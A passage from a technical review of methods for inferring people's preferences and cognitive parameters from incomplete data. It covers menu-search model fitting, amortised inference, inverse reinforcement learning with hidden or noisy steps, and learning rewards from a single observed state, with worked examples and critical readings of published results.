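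Kangasrääsiö and colleagues first fitted one unknown, the duration of a fixation (the pause the eye makes on an item), to the pooled completion times. The fitted value was 244 milliseconds, which gave an average completion time of 0.93 seconds, close to the observed 0.92. A value of 400 milliseconds, taken from earlier literature, had given 1.49 seconds. But when they split the trials by whether the target was present, the fitted model took four to six times as long as people to notice that the target was missing. Those trials were too few to affect the pooled average much.

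Fitting the two kinds of trial separately didn't solve the problem, because no fixation duration could make the model end its search as quickly as people did. In the eye-tracking data, some participants decided after a single look that the target was missing, presumably because they remembered the menu. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues therefore added a delay for selecting an item and a probability of recalling the whole menu at first glance, which greatly improved the fit.

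Kangasrääsiö and Kaski then estimated a full posterior for these three parameters, with a slightly different model of what the user sees at each glance. They tested 1,000 candidates, each with five million training sessions. The most probable values were a fixation duration of 260 milliseconds, a recall probability of 0.80 and a selection delay of 50 milliseconds. The posterior left considerable uncertainty about the recall probability and the delay. It also showed a trade-off, since longer fixations with better recall produce similar times to shorter fixations with worse recall. Recall probably wasn't constant, because participants saw the same menus repeatedly and learned them.

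The table compares the fitted models with the participants. None of the fits used the numbers of eye movements.

| | Time, target absent | Time, target present | Eye movements, target absent | Eye movements, target present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 470–490 ms | 970 ms | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Kangasrääsiö and colleagues, fixation duration only | 1,500 ms | 770 ms | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| The same, with selection delay and recall | 570 ms | 980 ms | 1.8 | 2.1 |
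| Kangasrääsiö and Kaski | 430 ms | 980 ms | 1.4 | 3.1 |

The last model matches the completion times best, taking 430 milliseconds when the target was absent (470 observed) and 980 when it was present (970 observed). It matches eye movements clearly less well than the model above it, which had a selection delay of about 300 milliseconds instead of 50. With the target present, the last model makes 3.1 eye movements, compared with 2.2 for people.

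Different patterns of looking can produce the same completion time. Participants made 2.2 fixations averaging 420 milliseconds, for a total of about 920 milliseconds. The model makes 3.1 fixations of 260 milliseconds, for a total of about 810. Movements between items and the selection delay account for the rest of the completion time. A few long looks can take about as long as many short ones, just as Alice's park and market routes take the same time. A good match to the summary is therefore weak evidence about the hidden behaviour. An observer with only the completion times would have had good reason to prefer the wrong account of how people search.

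The learning algorithm can also add errors. An earlier version of the menu model had learned to look at the top item and then jump to the fifth, where the second group of related items begins. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues ran it three more times and did not get this pattern again. They concluded that several search strategies are probably almost equally good, so training can end with any of them. In that case, even the correct $\theta$ doesn't determine what the simulated agent does.

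*Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues, 2019), a later paper on the same approach, warns that weak fitting methods can lead researchers to reject valid models or keep ones they should discard. Better fitting prevents the first mistake more easily than the second, since a wrong model can fit a coarse summary of the data very well.

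### Training a network to do the inference

Fitting two parameters for a single participant took the 2016 study 22 hours on 60 processors, and the next participant meant starting again. Amortised inference does the expensive work once and reuses it. The program draws many values of $\theta$ from the prior, simulates a summary $y$ for each, and trains a neural network to output a probability distribution $q(\theta \mid y)$. Training minimises the average of

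$$-\log q(\theta \mid y),$$

which is large when the network gives a low probability to the value that really generated the summary. With enough examples and a flexible enough network, the best possible output is the posterior itself. A new observation then takes a fraction of a second.

Deistler and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated ball thrown with a fixed force at an unknown angle. The observer sees only how far it goes. A distance of 13 metres fits a low throw or a high one, but nothing in between. After training on 1,000 simulated throws, a network returns a distribution over angles with two peaks. They also point out that when an observer has many separate records, training a network on the likelihood of a single record and then multiplying the likelihoods can take fewer simulations. The learned likelihood replaces the Monte Carlo average, but the observer then needs a further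 sampling step to get the posterior.

Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023), in *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, apply amortised inference to models of typing, menu selection and pointing, for which older methods could take hours or days per user. Other work speeds up a different part of the calculation. Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski (2023), in *Differentiable user models*, replace the slow user simulator with a fast neural approximation. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) describes a network that learns to solve the agent's decision problem, after which the observer can use standard gradient-based inference methods.

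Amortisation still requires solving the agent's problem, but moves that work to the training stage. One earlier method solved the problem for many rewards in advance and learned how rewards relate to demonstrations, but Bajgar and colleagues note that it can handle only very small problems.

The loss of accuracy can also be large. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) simulated a planning task in which a player pays to uncover rewards hidden in a branching tree, then picks a path through it. The observer had to infer how many steps ahead the player planned (one, two or three) and how many uncovered values it remembered (two or five). In a tree five levels deep, exact inference found the right combination in 88% of tests and the network found it in 46%, compared with 17% for guessing.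 The network inferred memory well but planning depth poorly.

The network correctly ranked the trees by how much they would reveal, so it could help someone design an experiment even though its conclusions about individual players were unreliable. In the shallowest tree, all the players behaved in practically the same way, so exact inference did no better than guessing, and faster inference can't help there.

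The planning models in this recent work also need detailed records. Dubey and colleagues' network uses every click, and it learned from exact posteriors computed beforehand. *More Than Irrational* (2025) presents a way to infer the limits of a user's memory while she works, but the method requires the probability of each action and assumes that the observer knows how the environment responds.

The most flexible system so far does not cover planning. In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained one network to fit more than 14.6 billion variants of models of quick decisions, in which evidence builds up until it triggers a response. Training took about a day on a single graphics processor, and the network's errors were only slightly larger than those of networks trained for one variant each. When they extended it to a model with a parameter for the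 effect of attention, neither their network nor one built for the purpose could recover that parameter, which suggests that the simulated data did not contain enough information to determine it.

Huang and colleagues also distinguish computing a posterior from showing that the model behind it is adequate. Amortisation can make the second problem worse. Deistler and colleagues warn that when real data fall outside the range of the simulations, for example because a gust carried the ball further than the simulator allows, a network may return a confident but meaningless posterior. They recommend simulating data from the prior and checking that they cover the real observations. This check would catch the gust but not the error in the menu model, which produced the right completion times with the wrong eye movements.

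Correcting for a wrong simulator requires extra information. According to *MA-SBI* (2026), a leading method needs real observations with known true parameters, which are usually unavailable when people need simulation-based inference. It instead proposes learning a correction from text that accompanies the data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) drops the simulator and trains a network to infer rewards directly from human trajectories. Its training data must come from people whose rewards are already known. An observer could collect such data by assigning people goals, but would then have to assume that they pursue their own goals in the same way.

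## Trajectories with gaps, noise or unrecorded context

Many datasets record the agent's behaviour step by step rather than as a single total, but some steps are missing, some readings are wrong, or something the agent could see was not recorded. The summary function σ covers all of these cases. Because the data still come in steps, the observer can often work with the likelihood directly instead of simulating whole datasets.

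### Leaving hidden steps out

Occlusion means that the agent is sometimes out of the observer's sight. Suppose Alice's tracker works on the street but not under the trees in the park. The simplest response is to use the visible steps and leave out the rest, as Bogert and Doshi (2014) did in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*. Bogert and Doshi required the expected feature totals to match the recorded ones only in places that the observer can see:

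$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t:\, s_t \text{ visible}} f_k(s_t, a_t)\Big] = \hat f_k ,$$

where $\hat f_k$ is the average total of feature $k$ over the visible steps.

If a feature occurs only in hidden places, as the lake does here, both sides of its equation are zero whatever its weight. The usual fitting method adjusts each weight according to the difference between the two sides, so it never changes this one. Yet the weight affects the visible data, since Alice will use the main road less if she loves the lake. Bogert and Doshi therefore used a search method that compares weights without a gradient. A partial record still gives fewer constraints than a full one, so more rewards fit.

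In one experiment, two robots patrolled a corridor while a third watched through an open door. The third robot had to infer what the patrollers were trying to do, predict their movements and reach a goal without either of them spotting it. With real robots, it could see only about 10% of the positions, and its success rate rose to about 60% as it watched for longer. In simulations, after 350 seconds of watching, it did as well as a robot that knew the patrollers' policies from the start. However, patrols suit this approach because the robots repeat the same simple route, so an observer can infer much of what happens out of sight from when they reappear.

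### Filling hidden steps in

Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, fill the gaps with every possible completion, weighted by its probability. Let $y_i$ be the visible part of trajectory $i$ and $z$ a possible hidden part. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from random weights and alternates between two steps:

1. The E-step uses the current weights $\theta^{(t)}$ to work out how likely each completion is, and averages the feature totals accordingly:

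$$\hat f^{(t)} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_z P(z \mid y_i; \theta^{(t)})\, f(y_i, z).$$

2. The M-step treats these averages as if they came from complete records. It finds new weights under which the expected totals match them, $\mathbb{E}_{\theta^{(t+1)}}[f] = \hat f^{(t)}$.

The procedure stops when the weights no longer change.

Suppose that Alice took the main road on three of ten trips, went through the park on three and went past the market on one. On the other three, the tracker failed after she had left the main road, and it fails equally often on both scenic routes. If we first guess that she likes the two equally, the E-step counts each incomplete trip as half a park trip and half a market trip, giving totals of 4.5 and 2.5. The M-step fits the bonuses to those totals, and the next E-step uses the new odds to get 4.93 and 2.07. The totals converge to 5.25 and 1.75, the same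 three-to-one ratio as in the complete scenic trips, with $\theta \approx 2.56$ and $\phi \approx 1.46$. Discarding the incomplete trips would give the same ratio but raise the main road's apparent share from 30% to 43%.

EM guarantees only a local optimum. Each M-step has a fixed target and is easy to solve, but in the full problem the target depends on the weights through $P(z \mid y; \theta)$, which makes the problem non-convex. EM improves the fit gradually from its starting weights, so the optimum it reaches depends on those weights, and it may miss a better one.

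EM can also simply return its first guess about the hidden steps. If the tracker had failed on all seven scenic trips, a first guess of three to one in favour of the park would split them three to one, and the M-step would return the same odds. A first guess in favour of the market would also come back unchanged. Bogert and colleagues run EM from several random starting points and keep the solution with the highest entropy, the one that spreads probability most evenly over trajectories. This makes a poor result less likely but doesn't rule it out.

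In a test of the method, a person sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour. Half of the balls were soft clay, which a firm grip would deform. A camera and a motion-capture system recorded the movements but not the force of the grip. Gentle movements take longer on average, so the timing gave a clue to the force. A robot arm learned a reward from one run of the task and then sorted 24 balls.

When the learning method ignored the hidden force, its weights for gentle handling stayed at zero, and the robot damaged 11 balls. The robot did better with the gradient-free method from 2014, damaging 5 balls and dropping 3. With EM, it damaged none and dropped one, the same result as when it learned from data that included the type of grip.

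The learned reward was less accurate than this result suggests. With the grip recorded, the weights on handling red and green clay balls gently were both 0.50. With EM, they were 0.37 for red and 0.01 for green. Both rewards make the robot handle all the clay balls gently, but anyone who read the EM weights as the person's preferences would conclude that the person cared much more about the red ones.

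EM also had less of an advantage in a simulation where a drone watched a fugitive cross partly forested land. EM and the gradient-free method both eventually reached zero error when the forest was in fixed places, but only EM still worked when the forest cover changed from one trajectory to the next.

Long gaps take a lot of computation to fill because the number of possible completions grows with every hidden step. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran EM on the patrol task with a time limit. When the watching robot could see little, more than half of the runs timed out. Their incremental version processes one trajectory at a time, starting from the previous weights and keeping a running average of the feature totals. It learned about as accurately and up to four times as fast. With everything visible, the robot reached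 its goal in about 65% of runs using the incremental version, compared with at most 40% using ordinary EM. Timeouts can't explain the whole difference, since only about 10% of those ordinary EM runs timed out.

### Summing hidden steps out

Sengadu Suresh and Doshi (2022), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, search directly for the reward with the highest posterior probability. This is called the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate. They marginalise over whatever the observer did not see, and also allow for mistakes in what the observer did see. Up to notation, their estimate is

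$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; p(\theta) \prod_i \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta) \prod_{t \text{ visible}} O(o_{i,t} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $o_{i,t}$ is the sensor reading at step $t$ of trajectory $i$, and $O$ is the probability of that reading given the agent's true state and action. A hidden step contributes no factor $O$, so the sum includes everything the agent could have done there. If the sensors are error-free, the sum is only over the hidden steps.

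To shorten the sum, the algorithm searches forwards from the last reading before a gap and backwards from the first reading after it, and keeps only the possibilities that both searches find. It then improves the weights by gradient ascent. The objective can have several peaks, so gradient ascent can stop at the wrong one, which is the same problem Sengadu Suresh and Doshi criticise in EM. The algorithm also returns a single point, and on Alice's curve of equally good values the prior would determine which one.

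The experiment compared the two methods on onion sorting. A robot watched 12 demonstrations in which a person inspected onions and put the blemished ones in a bin. Each demonstration had about 135 steps, of which about four were hidden because somebody walked past the camera. The image-recognition software was wrong about 30% of the time, and both methods used the same model of these errors. The robot then sorted 50 onions with each learned policy.

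| | Onions put in the bin | Of these, blemished | Blemished onions left out of the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal MAP | 25 | 23 (92%) | 7 of 30 |
| EM | 26 | 16 (62%) | 9 of 25 |

The difference in how many binned onions were actually blemished is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. The difference in how many blemished onions the robot missed is only about one standard error. Marginal MAP was also more than ten times as fast on this task, though slightly slower on a small test problem. Only 3% of the steps were hidden, so the experiment tests how the methods handle noise more than how they handle gaps.

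In the small problem, which had 30% noise and 4 of every 15 steps hidden, the true reward weights were −0.5 and −1 for two places to avoid and 0.1 for the goal. The method estimated −0.72, −0.84 and 0.69. All the signs were correct, but the estimated weight for the goal was about seven times the true one.

### Noisy positions

Sengadu Suresh and Doshi measured the error rate in advance and treated it as known. Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, instead let training determine how far to trust the sensor. They used 92 videos of people walking to, from and past parked cars. The pedestrians know where they are, but the observer has only the output of a tracking program, so a probability distribution over positions replaces each observed state. If $s_t$ is the true position and $u_t$ the tracker's reading, the model is

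$$p(s, u \mid \theta) \propto \exp \sum_t \Big[\theta \cdot f(s_t) + \theta_o \log p(u_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The term $p(u_t \mid s_t)$ is a bell curve centred on the true position, and the features $f$ describe the surroundings, such as grass, pavement or a nearby car. With $\theta_o = 1$, the reading is weighted exactly as the bell curve implies, and with $\theta_o = 0$, it has no effect. An unreliable tracker should end up with a low $\theta_o$.

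For example, suppose a signal from Alice's phone is 1.5 times as likely if she is in the park as if she is on the street beside it, and her known preferences make the park twice as likely as the street. If the signal is given full weight, the odds are three to one, so the probability that she is in the park is 0.75. The probability is 0.71 if $\theta_o$ is 0.5, and 0.67 without the signal.

Given a start and a destination, Kitani and colleagues' model predicted people's paths better than a model that looked only one step ahead. It had also learned people's preference for the pavement over a shorter diagonal across the car park. The comparison did not use the tracker's readings, so it supports the model of pedestrians' preferences but not the treatment of noise.

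Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, point out that Kitani and colleagues' method cannot use the learned policy to improve its estimates of where the person was. Bogert and Doshi's method does this by repeating the E-step with a new distribution over whole trajectories each time the policy changes. It also allows for uncertainty about what caused a sensor reading, since a camera used to detect a robot's blue gripper might detect a passer-by's blue shirt instead.

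In a simulated onion-sorting task, this method made very few errors once it had four or more trajectories, if it started with a reasonable guess about the source of each reading. Without such a guess, it did not improve with more data. Neither did the common practice of treating the most likely state at each step as known, which discards the uncertainty in each trajectory before learning starts. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) also keeps that uncertainty, using a more general form of EM for noisy observations.

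### Context missing from the record

A missing variable is much harder to notice than a gap in a trajectory, which an observer can usually locate. Benac and colleagues give the example of doctors choosing between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors check each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset does not include the readings.

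Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would infer a reward under which B is the better treatment and a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. A softmax model with temperature 1 would estimate B's advantage as $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for every patient. A policy that maximised this reward would give B to everyone, which is the wrong treatment for exactly those patients whose doctors seemed to have made mistakes.

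Benac and colleagues do not try to recover the missing blood pressures. They assume that the experts' decisions were nearly optimal and ask how much information must be missing for that to be true. In their model, each trajectory $n$ has its own reward:

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_k \kappa(x, \mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

The first part, $\bar r$, is a reward shared by all trajectories, which depends only on the recorded state $x$ and the action $a$. The second part is a correction for one trajectory. The function $\kappa$ is close to 1 when $x$ is near a chosen centre $\mu_k$ and close to 0 far away, so $z_{n,k,a}$ says how much better or worse action $a$ becomes in that neighbourhood. The fitting has two phases:

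1. Set every $z$ to zero and fit the shared reward to all the data, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.
2. Freeze the shared reward. For each trajectory, find corrections that make the actions look nearly optimal, with a penalty on their total absolute size.

Freezing the shared reward ensures that the corrections explain only what the recorded data could not. A further penalty keeps the predictions for $z = 0$ close to those of the first phase. The correction also needs a fixed form, because if the model could multiply $z$ by any number, a tiny $z$ could have a huge effect, and the size of $z$ would not indicate the size of its effect.

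In the table, "matched" is the share of the experts' actions that the model got right. For the navigation tasks, it covers only the places where the hidden information mattered.

| Task | What was hidden or recorded | Matched, shared reward only | Matched, with corrections | Average size of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One hidden fact, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | One hidden fact, two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
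| Navigation | Two hidden facts, two turns | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All variables but one recorded | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements recorded | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All available variables used | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables used | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
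| Intensive care | Only time used | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, the agent knew whether to turn left or right, but the observer saw only the agent's position. The corrections were about the same size whether one hidden fact determined one turn or two, but more than doubled when there were two independent hidden facts. Their size therefore increased with the amount of missing information, not with the number of puzzling decisions.

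In the cancer simulator, which involved monthly chemotherapy decisions, the corrections grew as Benac and colleagues hid more of the patient's state. They were largest when the shared reward predicted worst. With only time recorded, those points were around months 3, 9 and 22. The method can therefore suggest where to look for a missing variable as well as how much is missing.

The intensive-care data covered 1,684 stays in which doctors managed low blood pressure with fluids, drugs, both or neither. Adding variables that predicted treatment poorly hardly changed the size of the corrections, but adding all the available variables more than halved it.

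The high match rates are less informative than the size of the corrections, because the method fits each trajectory's corrections to the same actions that it then has to match. Large enough corrections could encode the entire sequence of actions. In the intensive-care data, the final match was about 90% regardless of how many variables the model used. Benac and colleagues compare this with the 50–60% that the strongest earlier methods achieved on the same task, but predicting decisions without first seeing them is harder.

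### Good doctors or bad records

That size measures missing information only if the experts were close to optimal. Suppose instead that blood pressure is irrelevant to treatment, B is better for everyone, and doctors mistakenly choose A a quarter of the time. With one decision per patient, the dataset would look the same as before. Benac and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the choice depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the data collection more. Their method assumes that the doctors are close to optimal, so it would report their mistakes as missing information.

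The experiments don't test this assumption. In the simulations, the experts were competent and the experimenters hid the information themselves. A stricter test would give the method complete records of experts who make mistakes and check how large the corrections become. In the intensive-care data, the remaining 5.63 could reflect what doctors noticed at the bedside, differences in how they practise, errors, or a mixture.

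Repeated decisions can rule out some explanations of behaviour. If each patient is treated ten times and their blood pressure stays the same, competent doctors will give each patient the same treatment every time. If doctors instead made independent mistakes a quarter of the time, only about 6% of patients would receive the same treatment all ten times. But a doctor who wrongly believes in treatment A and gives it to all her patients will be just as consistent with each patient as a doctor who responds to blood pressure.

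Looking up the missing variable for a few patients would be more informative. In a sample of forty patients, about ten would have received A. If the doctors' choices had nothing to do with blood pressure, the chance that all ten had low pressure would be about one in a million. Finding that all ten did would show that the doctors were responding to blood pressure or something closely related to it. Judging whether A was the right treatment for those ten patients would still require knowing how they fared.

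## Inferring preferences from a single observed state

Sometimes an observer sees only the state an agent has left behind, not the actions that led to it. Suppose Alice buys a household robot and tells it to go to a door across the room, forgetting to add that it should not knock over the vase on the way. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that the robot can infer the missing instruction from the state of the room. Alice has been walking through the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be surprising if she didn't mind breaking it. People arrange their homes and workplaces partly to suit themselves, so the state of a room is evidence about their preferences. This evidence is most useful for learning what the robot should avoid doing, because people easily forget to mention that.

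### The likelihood of the final state

This is a case of inference from summary data in which σ returns only the last state. Let $s_0$ be the state the robot observes and $s_{-T}$ the state in which Alice started, $T$ steps earlier. The likelihood adds up every past that ends in $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

Shah and colleagues assume that Alice is softmax-rational and that her reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights $\theta$. They adjust the weights by gradient ascent, using

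$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

The last factor is the adjustment the robot would make if it had watched the whole of trajectory $\tau$. The robot averages these adjustments over all the pasts that could have led to $s_0$, weighting each past by its probability given $s_0$ and the current $\theta$. If Alice goes around the vase in nearly all the probable pasts, the average is close to the adjustment the robot would have made after watching her do so.

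Shah and colleagues call the method Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. In a small grid world, a step-by-step recursion like the one for trip durations gives the exact sum, so RLSP needs no random simulations. They also tried sampling from the full posterior, but this was slower and noisier, so they report results for a single best set of weights.

### What an intact vase shows

Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that Alice cares about the vase. An indifferent person breaks a vase on her path with probability 0.5, and a caring one with probability 0.02. If the vase was on Alice's path and is intact, the robot's confidence rises to

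$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.98}{0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.66 .$$

If the vase was never near her path, it would be intact whether she cared or not, so the robot's confidence stays at 50%. The table lists other cases, treating each pass as independent.

| What the robot knows | Probability if she is indifferent | Probability if she cares | Confidence that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, she passed it once | 0.50 | 0.98 | 66% |
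| Intact, she passed it five times | 0.03 | 0.90 | 97% |
| Intact, even odds that she passed it once | 0.75 | 0.99 | 57% |
| Intact, she never went near it | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Broken, she passed it once | 0.50 | 0.02 | 4% |

One broken vase is much stronger evidence about Alice's preferences than one intact vase. An intact vase is strong evidence only if she has had several chances to break it, so the inference depends heavily on the robot's assumptions about where she has been and for how long.

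### Tests in grid worlds

A robot that maximised only the inferred reward would tend to do nothing, since the inference makes $s_0$ look like the best possible state. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the robot an explicit but incomplete task reward, and had it maximise a weighted sum of that reward and the inferred one. The robot knew how the environment worked, where Alice had started and which features might matter, such as the number of broken vases.

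The experiments compared RLSP with two general precautions and with a robot that followed only the explicit reward. One precaution penalises any change in the features of $s_0$. The other, relative reachability, penalises actions that make other states harder to reach than if the robot did nothing.

| Environment | Explicit reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
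| Vase on the way to the door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train on the way | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no explicit reward | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, explicit reward includes this | succeeds | depends on the size of the penalty | depends on the size of the penalty | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, explicit reward omits this | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
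| Vase far from Alice's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

With the toy train, the robot that avoided change immediately broke the train to keep it in the same place. RLSP gave no weight to the train's position because the position did not help explain the final state.

In the apple environment, the basket was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived. RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket, and the robot went on picking them. In the battery environment, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. A wish to keep the train running explains this state almost as well as a dislike of batteries does, and RLSP inferred that Alice had both to some degree. The robot still did the right thing and put the remaining battery in the train.

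The robot's confidence stays at 50% in the case of the far-away vase, which was far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked over the vase. The two precautions don't depend on what Alice did, so they protected the vase but also left the apples unpicked. Shah and colleagues built these environments to show what the method can and cannot do, so the number of successes doesn't indicate how often it would work in a real home.

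### Unknown starting points and durations

A robot switched on for the first time would not normally know where Alice had started. When Shah and colleagues replaced the known starting state with equal probabilities for all states, the penalty for breaking the nearby vase shrank, as in the 57% case above. The weight on apples also shrank, because one or both apples might have been in the basket from the beginning. The change also removed an error that RLSP had made with the known start, when it wrongly inferred that Alice liked carpets because most of the possible routes crossed one.

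The robot now also avoided the far-away vase, since Alice might have started somewhere from which the shortest route led through it. Shah and colleagues count this as an improvement, and in this test it was, because Alice did care about vases. But if she hadn't cared, she would have left the room in exactly the same state, and the robot would have reached the same conclusion about her.

The assumed duration matters more. If the robot assumes that Alice has taken only one or two steps, almost any reward could explain the state. If it assumes far too many, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is better evidence that Alice was careful. But it does worse at learning what to do, because two apples after a hundred steps suggest that Alice hardly wanted apples, since she could have picked many more.

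The method also misses preferences that people have not acted on. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which everybody wants but nobody put there. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) adds the case of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. It would be hard to tell from the mess how clean he wants it.

### Simulating backwards with neural networks

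The exact calculation has to go through every state, which is impossible for a simulated animal whose joints can take any angle. Lindner and colleagues replace the sum with a sample of pasts, generated in reverse. One neural network, the inverse policy, proposes an action that could have led to the current state. Another, the inverse dynamics model, proposes the state before that action. Their method, Deep RLSP, repeats three steps:

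1. Simulate backwards from $s_0$ for $T$ steps and total the features along the way.
2. Simulate forwards from the states where those pasts begin, using a policy trained on the current reward, and total the features again.
3. Increase the weights of features that were more common in the backward simulations, and reduce the weights of those that were more common in the forward ones.

Suppose the current guess is that Alice likes breaking vases. The forward simulations break the vase, but the backward ones contain an intact vase because they start from one. The update then lowers the reward for breaking vases.

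Deep RLSP also learns its features instead of relying on a handwritten list. A single state contains too little information to show which features matter, so a network that learned features from that state alone could assign a reward of 1 to $s_0$ and 0 to every other state. Lindner and colleagues therefore learn the features separately, by training a network to compress and reconstruct states, mostly on data from random movements.

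Deep RLSP with handwritten features produced the desired behaviour in every grid world where RLSP had. Lindner and colleagues then tested the full method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained an expert policy on the true reward for each task and gave Deep RLSP between one and 50 states from the expert's runs. For comparison, a simpler method rewarded states with features like those of $s_0$, without simulating the past. GAIL, an established imitation method, also received the expert's action and the next state. The table gives average scores over three runs with a single state.

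| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Similar features | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah, run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Half-cheetah, run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| One-legged hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| One-legged hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

These results only weakly support simulating the past. The simpler method did clearly better at running backwards, and the pole-balancing average of 303 has a standard error of 299, so one run earned nearly all the points. Unlike a photograph, a "state" here includes the speed of every joint. One state of a running cheetah therefore shows which way it is going and how fast, which probably explains why copying the state's features worked so well.

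Two less ordinary skills are better evidence for Deep RLSP. From one state, it learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg and edge forwards, though the cheetah sometimes fell. It needed 50 states to reproduce jumping closely, probably because a single mid-air state doesn't determine the rest of the jump. The simpler method produced nothing resembling either skill. Lindner and colleagues judged these results by watching videos because their attempt to measure similarity was inconclusive.

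The learned rewards were less reliable than the behaviour. When Lindner and colleagues trained new policies more thoroughly on the rewards inferred for these two skills, the cheetah jumped erratically, and in the balancing task it tended to fall over or do forward flips. Deep RLSP had imitated the expert without finding a reward that would lead a strong optimiser to do the same. It also simulated only ten steps into the past, because errors in the inverse dynamics model accumulated over longer periods. It relied on an accurate simulator for the forward steps, and when a learned model replaced the simulator, the resulting reward and policy did not work in the actual environment.

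### Snapshots taken mid-journey

RLSP assumes that the robot sees the end of Alice's activity, but a photograph usually catches people halfway through something. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, infer where someone is going from one such snapshot, without assuming how long they have been travelling. If the photograph shows the agent at $x$, the likelihood of goal $g$ is

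$$p(x \mid g) = \sum_{\pi \text{ through } x} \frac{p(\pi \mid g)}{|\pi|} ,$$

where $\pi$ is a complete path from any possible starting point to $g$, and $|\pi|$ is its length. Dividing by the length assumes that the photograph was equally likely to catch the agent at any point along the way. Suppose Alice is at a corner that she would certainly pass on a five-square walk to the bakery or a twenty-square walk to the station. The likelihoods are 1/5 and 1/20, so if the two goals were equally likely beforehand, there is an 80% chance that she is going to the bakery.

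Lopez-Brau and colleagues had earlier estimated this sum by simulating whole journeys and discarding those that missed $x$. On a seven-by-seven grid, this took more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal. Chandra and colleagues avoid this waste by starting at $x$, simulating forwards to the goal and tracing backwards to a possible start. They took the idea from computer graphics, where programs trace light from the camera back to the lamp because most light from the lamp never reaches the camera. At each backward step, their method randomly either stops or continues, so a path can have any length. It then reweights the paths to correct for how it sampled them.

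They tested the method on three tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a grid to reach one of three gems. In the second, it may need to fetch a key and open a door before reaching a gem. In the third, someone spelling a word with six letter blocks has to leave before finishing, and the observer infers the word and which blocks the person has touched. The table gives the average error after ten samples, measured against the new method's own results after 1,000. An error of 0 means identical probabilities, and 1 means no overlap.

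| Task | Discarding journeys | Tracing backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gems, two possible entrances | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Gems, any starting point | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Doors and keys | 0.38–0.41 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Letter blocks | 0.99 | 0.36 |

Chandra and colleagues describe the ten-sample results as nearly converged, which is accurate for the gems but somewhat overstated for the blocks. The new method's advantage also shrinks when the reference is 10,000 samples from the older method. On doors and keys, the errors are then 0.46–0.67 for the older method and 0.31–0.41 for the new one.

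For each task, 200 people also made the same inferences from snapshots, and their answers correlated strongly with the model's probabilities. This supports the method as a model of how people interpret a scene. It is weaker evidence that the inferences are correct, since people and the model could share mistaken assumptions about how others behave.

Another example, which uses no human data, has a thief running for the exit of a museum while a guard tries to catch him. The observer doesn't know which of the two is the thief or which door is the exit. In some symmetrical positions, the model identified the exit with confidence but could not distinguish the thief from the guard. Lindner and colleagues point out that real environments usually result from many people acting at once, each constrained by the others, whereas Deep RLSP attributes everything to one person. A snapshot of how a whole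 population is distributed requires another model, in which each member responds to all the others.

### Later work

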